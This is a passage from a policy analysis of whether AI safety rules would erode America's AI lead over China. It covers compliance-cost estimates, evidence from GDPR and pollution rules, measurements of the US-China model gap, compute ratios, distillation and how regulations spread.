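For later years, all three models' estimates of the work required by the California rules were much higher than the state's. For risk assessments, the state assumed 18 to 36 hours a year, while ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150 and Claude and Grok estimated 150 to 240. Rinehart concluded that all official estimates are probably too low.

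The evidence for that is thin. ChatGPT's first-year figures were partly or wholly below the official ones for all three rules. The exercise also compares forecasts only with other forecasts, not with what companies spent, so agreement among the models might only mean that they all overestimate paperwork. In September 2025 Rinehart repeated the exercise with four models and another California bill on automated decisions. The ten-year cost estimates per firm differed by a factor of 13, although the lowest was for firms that use such systems and the highest for firms that build them. Gemini's estimate of a developer's first-year cost alone ranged from $27,000 to $105,000.

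The ten-year dollar totals in the March article also look wrong. The article puts the cost of California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. But the state's figures, which the article quotes, are $207 million for the first year and $31 million to $62 million for each year after that. Over ten years, that is $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion.

The exercise is more useful for questioning the official numbers. The figure of 333 hours for federal reporting is the government's total of 5,000 hours divided by 15, the largest number of companies it expected to be covered. If only five companies had to report and the total stayed the same, each would need 1,000 hours, close to Claude's estimate. Three industry groups told the government that 5,000 hours was far too low. In 2018 Congress's audit office found that some official paperwork estimates were far too high and others far too low, and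 that many rested on an analyst's personal judgment.

### Adjusting for who made the estimate

Industry forecasts need the largest discount. Simpson cites a 1997 study in which the economist Hart Hodges compared cost predictions, mainly from industry, with later figures for 12 environmental and workplace rules. Every prediction was too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. Harrington and colleagues point out that Hodges sometimes compared one forecast with a later forecast, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a trade association's figure for direct costs is best read as a ceiling. Its list of the tasks a rule would require may be more reliable than its prices, because firms know their own operations and notice tasks that officials miss.

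Regulators' estimates can be too high or too low, so no standard discount is justified. An estimate from the rule's sponsors needs checking for what they left out, and one from a language model needs checking for the hours assigned to each task. For any estimate, it helps to ask whether it subtracts the cost of what firms already do, how many firms or products it covers, and whether it is based on the final text of the rule.

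It then makes sense to run the test with a wide range of costs. The hypothetical rule adds an estimated 4 percent to the cost of training a model, which delays a company by about 9 days. If that estimate were as far below the truth as the worst underestimate in Simpson's sample, the real figure would be close to 20 percent and the delay about 41 days. If it were as far above the truth as the worst overestimate, the delay would be less than a day. Even 41 days would not let the rival catch up if the lead is the six to nine months that David Sacks described, so there is no need to settle which estimate is right. If the lead were one month, the answer would depend on the estimate, and it would be worth paying someone to count the hours properly.

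## Whether higher costs lead to lost market share, production or innovation

The size of a compliance cost doesn't show whether it will make a firm lose market share, produce less or innovate less. The best evidence comes from rules that applied to some firms but not to similar ones, because researchers can compare the two groups. Much of this evidence concerns pollution, which American regulators have restricted more tightly in some places and industries than in others since the 1970s.

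### Pollution rules and factories

The pollution haven hypothesis is the idea that polluting industries will move to places with weak rules. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the research and found little evidence that environmental rules greatly harm competitiveness. Estimates of the effect on exports, trade flows and plant location were small, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, or dependent on the method used. The usual explanation is that pollution control is a small part of most firms' costs.

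Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, doubted that this was a full explanation. Even a small cost should have some effect, and some studies had oddly found that industries with high pollution costs were strong exporters. One problem is that an industry that depends on a local port or mine may stay put when the government there tightens its rules. Strict rules and heavy industry then occur together, which makes the rules look harmless. Another is that when the dirtiest part of an industry moves abroad, the part that remains is cleaner, so its pollution costs understate how strict the rules are. They allowed for these problems in a study of American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986, and found that net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most.

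*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a later review (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), supports a limited version of the hypothesis. Environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where firms put their plants, particularly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But these effects are small compared with general trends in production. Anyone who claims that a rule will drive away an industry therefore needs to show that the industry is especially vulnerable.

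*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) measures productivity under the Clean Air Act, which imposes stricter rules on factories in counties that miss air quality standards. Similar plants can therefore face different rules because of where they are. Across nearly 1.2 million plant observations from 1972 to 1993, stricter rules were associated with a 2.6 percent fall in how much polluting plants produced from the same inputs. That figure leaves out plants that closed, and rising prices can hide a fall in physical output. Correcting for both raised the estimated fall to 4.8 percent, which cost manufacturers about $21 billion a year, or 8.8 percent of their profits. Productivity seemed to rise, however, under carbon monoxide rules.

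These are substantial losses, but the comparison is between American counties. It shows that regulated plants were at a disadvantage against other American plants, but not how much business went to foreign ones.

The feared losses did not appear under Europe's carbon market. Since 2005, power stations and large factories in the EU have needed a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, while many foreign competitors have not. According to the OECD paper *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, the system reduced emissions by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012, and its effects on firms' economic performance were either insignificant or positive. But governments gave away most of the permits in those years, so the result is weaker evidence about rules whose full cost falls on firms.

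### Rules that might pay for themselves

Some economists expect regulation to help the firms that have to obey it. Under the Porter hypothesis, set out in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995), a strict, well-designed rule makes a firm reexamine its products and methods. The firm may then find savings it had overlooked, or develop a technology it can sell abroad when other countries adopt similar rules. If these gains exceed the cost of compliance, the rule has made the firm more competitive.

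Even a firm looking for profit may need a regulator to point out savings, because managers miss opportunities and the firm may avoid research whose results its competitors could copy.

The evidence supports only part of the hypothesis. Environmental rules lead firms to develop cleaner technology and do less research on polluting technology, according to LSE's *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2014). But the new technology doesn't seem to raise firms' profits enough to cover the cost of the rules. Jaffe and colleagues had found no systematic evidence for the hypothesis in 1995, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato reached much the same conclusion as the LSE paper in 2017. The whole economy may still gain, because other firms can build on the new technology. It is therefore risky for supporters of a safety rule to assume that regulated firms will recover their costs, and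 the case for the rule should hold even if they don't.

### Innovation below a size threshold

In France, several labor regulations apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. A firm with 49 employees has less reason to invent, because a popular product may require it to hire more people and take on those duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023), which uses patents to measure innovation, found that a smaller share of firms innovated just below the threshold and that firms of that size responded less to growing demand. The data cover more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology think tank.

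In a 2021 version of the study, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the regulations reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4 percent. Most of the reduction came from firms innovating less. The rest came from fewer new firms and from activity shifting to small firms. This estimate is less certain than the dip at the threshold, because it depends on an economic model of how all firms behave.

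The loss was confined to incremental improvements. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a firm willing to cross the threshold will aim for a breakthrough, because growing to just 51 employees would bring the extra duties for little gain. If safety rules had the same effect, a country would lose small improvements before it lost major advances. That is somewhat reassuring for a technological leader, but a labor rule triggered by headcount is only a loose guide to the effects of safety testing.

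### Apps and investment under GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on May 25, 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and covers any company, wherever it is based, that handles the data of EU residents. Regulators can fine violators up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent. The apps that disappeared had few users. The drop in launches mattered more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. The paper estimated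 that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, reply that Google probably removed many of the apps. Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store for the first time, and the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Developers acting independently are unlikely to have withdrawn that many apps on the same day. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after GDPR and had already been shrinking.

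Janßen and colleagues couldn't find a group of apps that GDPR had not affected. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with between 37.7 and 50 percent in six countries outside the EU. Either GDPR affected developers worldwide or something else did, such as Google's purge. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear quickly as those that didn't. GDPR could explain this, but so could the purge, because Google was removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

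The fall in new apps is better evidence. Launches fell by about half in both Google's store and Apple's, which Google does not control. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had developed an app and decided not to launch it. But launches began to fall before GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because the app boom was already ending.

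Even if GDPR caused all of these losses, they would not show that Europe lost ground, because developers in the six other countries lost apps at similar rates. A rule can do a lot of economic damage without helping a rival, and this is most likely when it also covers foreign firms.

The evidence that Europe lost ground is stronger for venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European deals with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. After GDPR took effect, European companies closed fewer deals and raised less money relative to companies elsewhere. The difference was largest for companies that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers, which are the ones one would expect a privacy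 law to affect most.

The size of the drop is much less clear. AdExchanger reports that the published study found a 36 percent relative fall in investment. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports that an early version found 17.6 percent fewer deals and 39.6 percent less money per deal, which together would cut funding in half. The same article also gives a fall of $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million, or about 15 percent. The estimates presumably give different weight to large and small deals. All of them are relative to funding elsewhere, so European funding may have shrunk or only grown more slowly. The data end in 2019, too soon to show whether investors came back.

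Newer research suggests that some American investors stayed but took a smaller role. In an early version of a 2025 study, Jia, Jin and colleagues found that Americans made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and invested less, especially in newer companies and those that relied on data. Americans also joined more deals led by European investors, which made up for part of the decline. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), the later version, adds that established American investors less often led a group of investors or funded a company alone. Start-ups can lose more than money as a result, because lead investors usually help run and promote the companies they back.

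### Is regulation why Europe is behind?

In early 2025 Vice President Vance told the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital regulations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Europe trails in technology. Its companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and American companies for 73 percent. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) accepts these figures but argues that digital regulation is not the main reason for the gap.

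Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, bases part of her argument on timing. The EU barely regulated the digital economy before 2010, yet Europe produced nothing comparable to Google, founded in 1998, or Facebook, founded in 2004, in those years. She also points out that European rules have mostly affected large American companies, which have kept innovating.

Bradford offers four other explanations. A European start-up must deal with 24 official languages and 27 sets of national laws to reach as many customers as an American one has at home. It struggles to raise large sums once it has outgrown its first investors. Harsh bankruptcy laws make founders more cautious, and Europe attracts fewer skilled immigrants. In a later article, she adds that strict employment laws make it harder for workers to move between firms.

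The timing argument is good evidence that digital rules did not create the gap. Its one weakness is that the EU already had a data protection law in 1995. Bradford considers that law less protective than GDPR, but she also cites Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar who blames the 1995 law for part of Europe's lag. Zarsky wrote that if the whole world had been under that law, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon."

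The success of large American companies under European rules is weaker evidence. Google had the resources to spend what it called "hundreds of years of human time" on GDPR, so its experience is a poor guide to how a start-up with ten employees would fare. Bradford acknowledges that GDPR has been harder on small companies.

Bradford also suggests that privacy rules can reward innovation, as the Porter hypothesis predicts. Her main example is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Meta expected to lose billions of dollars a year in advertising revenue, while Apple's own advertising revenue rose. But Bradford notes that Apple made the change largely as a business strategy. Much of Apple's gain may also have come at Meta's expense. The example shows that a company can profit from offering privacy, but not that a privacy law makes an industry more competitive.

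Several of her alternative causes are also regulation. Bankruptcy law, employment law and 27 sets of national rules all impose costs that a legislature could reduce. Her case therefore defends digital rules in particular, and someone who blames European regulation in general could agree with much of it. A rule that applies across the EU can also reduce costs if it replaces 27 national ones.

The larger difficulty is that Bradford does not measure how much each cause contributes, and says this would be hard. Europe and the United States differ in all these ways at once, so comparing the two cannot separate the causes. The same objection applies to anyone who blames the gap on regulation.

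Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, argues that GDPR has done Europe's technology industry more harm than good. That could be true even if Bradford is right about where the gap came from, because a rule can widen a gap it did not create. Anyone deciding whether to adopt a rule needs to know how much further behind it would leave the country. Studies of investment come closer to showing this than a history of Silicon Valley does.

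### Where the effects are large

Higher costs hurt a firm more when its profit margin is thin. Suppose a rule costs a firm 1 percent of its revenue and the firm cannot raise its prices. The firm loses a quarter of its profit if its margin was 4 percent, but only a twenty-fifth if its margin was 25 percent.

Trade determines whether a firm can pass the cost on to its customers. A 1 percent price rise might lose a firm 5 percent of its sales if foreign suppliers sell an identical product, but almost nothing if its product is hard to replace or the rule also covers imports. This is one reason to expect more harm in basic materials such as steel, which buyers can get from many countries, than in specialized equipment.

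Activities also differ in how easily they can move. An investor can make the next deal with a start-up in another country, but a steelworks owner who wanted to move would have to abandon the plant or wait until it wore out. A rule may therefore have little effect on existing factories for years while new ones are built elsewhere. A study that counts only closures in the first few years would miss this.

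Small firms suffer most from fixed costs. America's 500 largest companies reportedly spent an average of $16 million each on GDPR compliance by May 2018, according to Bradford. A small competitor could not pay even a tenth of that. Young companies also depend on outside investment, and in the early version of the GDPR investment study, deals for European companies up to three years old fell by 19 percent.

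### Separating a rule from a trend

Many industries are already losing ground when a new rule arrives. Europe's share of world chemical sales, for example, was falling before REACH took effect. To isolate the effect of a rule, researchers often compare the change in the regulated group with the change in a similar group that the rule does not cover:

Estimated effect = (regulated group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

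In an invented example, a regulated industry's output falls from 100 to 88 over four years, while output in a similar unregulated industry falls from 100 to 91. The regulated industry's output falls 3 points more, so the rule accounts for a loss of about 3 points, though its opponents might blame it for the whole 12-point fall.

This comparison is valid only if the two industries would otherwise have followed the same trend, so their records from before the rule need checking. If the regulated industry was already losing one point a year more than the other, it would have fallen 4 points further behind over four years without the rule. It fell only 3 points further behind, so there is no sign that the rule did any harm.

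The comparison group may also gain what the regulated group loses. If 2 points of output move from the regulated industry to the comparison industry, the gap between them widens by 4 points. The 4-point figure overstates the regulated industry's 2-point loss, but it is the relevant one for a claim about a rival because it measures how far apart the two sides have moved.

The date that separates "before" from "after" can be hard to choose. The EU adopted GDPR in April 2016, two years before it took effect. If firms responded during those two years, the "before" figures already contain part of the effect and the estimate will be too small. Jia, Jin and Wagman therefore checked both dates, and found much smaller effects after adoption than after the law took effect.

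Another check is whether the effect is strongest where the rule requires the most. This check supports the findings on venture capital, because companies that relied on data lost the most investment. It can't settle the dispute over apps, because GDPR and Google's purge would have affected many of the same apps. Data from Apple's store is more useful for settling that dispute, since the store was subject to GDPR but not to the purge.

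These methods work best with thousands of firms, and only a few companies train frontier AI models. The leading American ones also face largely the same state laws, so none of them can be an unregulated comparison. Chinese companies are a poor substitute because they have fewer chips and less capital. It is probably more useful to compare how long each stage of a company's work took before and after a rule. If a law requires testing before release, for example, the time between the end of training and release should grow, while training time should stay about the same. If training takes longer too, something other than the testing rule is probably slowing the company down.

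## Measuring how far behind the rival is

The delay formula starts from L, the number of months the rival needs to reach what the leader can do today. For China and the United States, estimates made since July 2026 range from just over one month to eleven. Most of them are compatible because they compare different models on different tests, and some count backward from today while others count forward.

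### Counting backward or forward

A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader reached the score the rival has now. A forward-looking gap is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's best score. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. The backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months, because K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell between those of two American models released that much earlier. The forward-looking gap was the time needed to match Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April. The trend in Chinese scores pointed to a match in March 2027, 11 months after that announcement. The separate trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, pointed to late December, a gap of almost nine months.

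The formula requires the forward-looking gap, because a safety rule affects levels of ability that the rival has yet to reach. Nobody can observe that gap until the rival reaches those levels, and the forecasts of it may already have been too long. Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23, six and a half months after Mythos Preview came out. On an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5, which scaling01 rates only a point below Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too long, because they used a different index.

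Backward-looking gaps are easier to measure, but they depend on the day chosen. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first public proprietary model with at least the same score to the day the open model's weights become public. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until the rival releases something better. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's own service since October 23. Counting to that date, the gap was only 52 days.

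A rival falls further behind between its releases, so its average gap over time is a better guide than its gap on release day. Moonshot released the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro about 100 days apart. A rival that releases a model every 100 days and is 64 days behind at each release will be 164 days behind just before the next one. Its average gap is 114 days, or nearly four months.

Epoch AI measured the gap for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models, open or closed, trailed by an average of seven months, with a low of four months and a high of 14. The high dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch AI does not seem to have updated this figure for 2026, but it has published one for open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models. From January to May 2026, open-weight models were an average of four months behind. Mozilla, the maker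 of Firefox, also put the gap at four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for Chinese models, because a Chinese company could keep a stronger model closed and some open-weight models are American. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier and so about three months behind the best Chinese model.

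All these figures also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training, the real American lead is longer than the public one. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American companies adds about a month. The public gap is the right measure for a claim about lost customers, but a claim about research or military capability depends on what each side has in private.

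### Which tests, and in what units

Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If the trends of July 2026 continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on Epoch AI's index.

The reason is how each index combines its tests. Artificial Analysis chooses the tests and their weights, and 58 percent of the total comes from work as an agent and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well. Epoch AI instead estimates one ability score for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each test, so that together they predict the results as well as possible:

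Predicted test score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the test's slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. A high score on an easy test adds little to a model's rating. scaling01 prefers this method for measuring general ability and regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Someone worried about sales might reasonably choose the Artificial Analysis index.

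The tests a developer chooses to report are a less reliable measure of the gap. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Developers can also train toward tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

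Some widely quoted gaps are measured in test scores rather than months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and Caixin Global (2026) reported its figure as 2.7 percent. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. Three percent could be a few weeks of progress on a test where scores are rising quickly, or a year on one where the last few questions are very hard.

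Converting points to months requires care, even with a good index. The four-month gap that Epoch AI found for open-weight models equaled 8 points on its index. The leaders had gained their latest 8 points unusually fast. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a follower improving at that rate would need almost seven months to reach the level the leaders had passed four months earlier.

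### Gaps in a single skill

A country can trail by more in one skill than in general ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed gaps of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, which Epoch AI tested with photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was level with a December 2025 American model overall and with a later one, from February 2026, in cybersecurity.

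The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and found a much wider gap. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 achieved the hardest goal, running any code the attacker likes on the target, in none of 41 tasks, while the American models achieved it in 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed. GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11.

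The results show that K3's rank near the top of general indexes was a poor guide to its ability to attack computers. A claim that a rule would make America lose its lead in cyber operations should therefore use the cybersecurity gap. The scores do not show how many months K3 was behind, because that would require knowing when an American model first scored about 32 percent on the same test. They also do not show that K3 was less than half as capable, because the later steps of the simulated attack take longer and need more specialist knowledge than the earlier ones.

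### Models and the capacity to run them

A country that matches its rival's best model may still lack the chips to run it for many users. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the American share of compute at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, a ratio of about 6 to 1. More recent estimates are higher. Parrack uses 9 to 1, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses 10 to 1. These ratios compare total computing power, so they depend on how one counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

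The United States' compute advantage matters more for deploying AI than for research. With equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, in proportion to its compute. The research advantage is smaller, partly because a single American lab has only part of the national total. Parrack's estimate of 1.9 times the research speed assumes that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so the gain in speed is smaller than the compute ratio and close to its square root.

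*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the best American training runs. CSIS judged that China had enough to match a run on about 100,000 chips, and possibly enough to keep up as American companies moved to 300,000 or 500,000. If current trends continued, however, one run could require millions of chips by 2030, and China's national total would then be a tighter limit.

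A safety rule that delays training does not take away any chips, so it could shorten the United States' lead in models by two months and leave its advantage in running them intact.

### Why China is not further behind

Most measured gaps between American and Chinese models are shorter than the difference in compute alone would produce, so Chinese companies must be making up the difference in some other way. The compute behind leading models grows about fivefold a year. If nothing but compute mattered, a country with a tenth of America's compute would be ln(10)/ln(5) years behind, or about 17 months. With Parrack's smaller ratio of 3.5 between individual labs, the lag would be about nine months.

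Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three possibilities for a company with a tenth of its competitors' compute. The company could invent better methods faster than they do, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models.

Epoch AI doubts that better ideas explain how Chinese companies keep up, because testing new methods takes compute and hiring researchers takes money, which both favor the richer company. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Chinese companies have still invented better methods. Chan told Congress that limited access to chips has pushed them to get more out of each one, and American labs have adopted several of their techniques, according to *America First*.

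A company that copies a method doesn't have to discover it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, working from limited public information. But a company that understood a new method at once would still have to train a model with it, and if that took three months, the leader would have made more progress by then. American companies can also copy Chinese methods, and more easily, because Chinese companies publish their weights.

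Distillation is the most promising of the three for a company with little compute, because it works mostly in one direction. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on outputs from its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from them. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones.

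How much distillation helps depends on the test. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3. The gap was wider on a test of graduate-level science, where the distilled model scored 62.1 percent and R1 scored 71.5. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can make up for a severalfold shortage of compute, but not a tenfold one.

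American policy tries to restrict both chips and distillation. David Feith, who supports chip controls, estimates that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and expects the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. But Chinese companies still have ways around the controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centers without importing them. A November 2026 American rule restricts this remote access, but it is too recent to have affected any of the measured gaps.

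If the restrictions work, the lead could grow even while a safety rule slows American companies. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that China's shortage of chips made the gap unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Anthropic goes further, arguing that whether America keeps its lead in 2028 depends on tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic develops some of the models being copied, so it would benefit from both measures.

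### Evidence on the spillover share

To measure how much of China's AI progress spills over from American work, researchers would need a period when American companies slowed down for a reason that did not also affect China. No such period has lasted long enough to study. The existing evidence is about how much Chinese models draw on American ones.

People who study the models disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter on open models, K3 was so strong that distillation could have contributed only "to a relatively small degree." The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought distillation from Claude, probably mainly Fable, clearly explained some of K3's strength but nowhere near all of it. The dates support a limited role for Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, enough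 time to influence the last stages of training but not to build a model of that size. Moonshot could still have used older Claude models from the start.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why K3 did so badly in the joint cybersecurity test. This would make sense if American models refuse to write attacks, since a company can't copy answers it never receives. The spillover share could then be high for everyday coding and low for the most dangerous skills.

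After K3 came out, Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, shared a rough breakdown of where its abilities came from. *America First* cites it, but warns that Leech's confidence in the numbers is unknown. Even an exact breakdown of the finished model could not show what Moonshot would have done without American models to learn from. The company might have spent more on its own data and lost only a few weeks.

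The history of the gap also offers some evidence of spillover. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes cycles in which a leader jumps ahead and open models then close most of the distance. DeepSeek V3, for example, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. But the same pattern would appear if two groups of researchers were working independently toward the same discoveries and one had started later.

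The compute gap can give a rough upper limit on the spillover share. Suppose the true lead is six months. If compute alone predicts a lead of 17 months, other factors have closed 11 of them, or about 65 percent. If it predicts nine months, they have closed about a third. The spillover share would be in this range if all of these factors came from the leader and shrank in proportion when the leader slowed down. But some of the catching up came from China's own research, and Chinese companies could go on learning from American models that are already public. The share should therefore be lower, at least for a short delay.

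### Figures to use

Most of the evidence puts the lead in general ability at three to nine months. Three months is Raschka's figure for December 2026. Nine months is the top of the range David Sacks gave in June, and is close to the lower forecasts and the results on private tests. Six months is a reasonable middle value. It is a little longer than the gaps between public models in 2026 because the formula uses the future lead and because American companies have unreleased models. For cybersecurity, six to seven months is better supported than either end of the range.

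The spillover share is closer to a guess. A range of 0.1 to 0.5, with 0.3 in the middle, fits the view that American models help Chinese companies noticeably but do not account for most of their progress. The table applies these figures to a three-month delay, on the assumption that China adopts no rules that slow its own companies.

| Case | Lead | Spillover share | Lead left after a three-month delay | Longest delay before the lead is gone |
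|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 months | 0.1 | 0.3 months | 3.3 months |
| Middle | 6 months | 0.3 | 3.9 months | 8.6 months |
| Optimistic | 9 months | 0.5 | 7.5 months | 18 months |

The cautious case is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes both a short lead and little spillover. If China is only three months behind with so much less compute, its companies are either learning a great deal from American ones or doing exceptionally good research of their own. Only the second explanation would justify a spillover share as low as 0.1. Nobody can rule that explanation out, but we don't need to settle the question if a rule leaves the United States ahead even in the cautious case.

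## Whether the rival will adopt similar rules

A rival that adopts a similar rule slows itself down, and because some of the leader's delay spills over to the rival, the rival's own rules can cost it less time and still preserve the lead. In the delay formula, the lead stays the same if those rules delay the rival by r = d(1 − s) months. If an American rule costs three months and 30 percent of that delay spills over to China, Chinese rules that cost 2.1 months would keep the gap the same. Timing also matters, because a rule that China copies five years later would not protect a six-month lead.

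### How strict rules spread

A government can require foreign companies that sell to its people to follow its rule. Some companies then follow the rule everywhere, because making two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter rule. Other governments may copy the rule's text, as some did with the EU's chemicals law, or negotiate a treaty like the one that protects the ozone layer.

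Bradford, the law professor who defends Europe's digital rules, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of strict EU rules through markets. She gives five conditions for it. The regulating government needs a large market, the ability to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rule has to cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for each market. When all five conditions hold, a rule can change products worldwide without any other government's consent.

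In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how trade can spread a rich market's strict rules, which he called the "California effect." Carmakers had to meet California's strict exhaust limits to sell cars there, and other American governments later adopted similar limits. Exporters can also help bring such rules to their own countries. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for American buyers supported stricter limits in Europe, which would cost their competitors more. The effect therefore requires a rich market with strict rules, foreign companies that depend on it, and a reason for them to want the same rule at home. Trade agreements also help. Vogel observed that most such rules were too cheap to force rich countries to choose between protection and competitiveness, so an expensive rule may not spread in the same way.

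GDPR tests both accounts, and the results are mixed. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide in 2018, as Bradford would predict. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which put them outside the law. So a company can divide its users by location if it has enough to gain.

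Governments also copied GDPR. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted more than 160 countries with data privacy laws by 2023, but about 120 already had one in 2017, before GDPR took effect, so the total exaggerates its influence. Laws that borrow its specific provisions, such as Brazil's, are better evidence, as are the changes Japan and South Korea made so that the EU would let personal data flow to them freely. The US Congress did not pass a comparable law, though American companies were among the most exposed to GDPR and some of them asked for one.

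China adopted the parts of GDPR that suited it, more than five years after the EU passed it. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 places many similar duties on companies and allows fines of up to 5 percent of annual turnover, but it leaves the state wide access to personal data.

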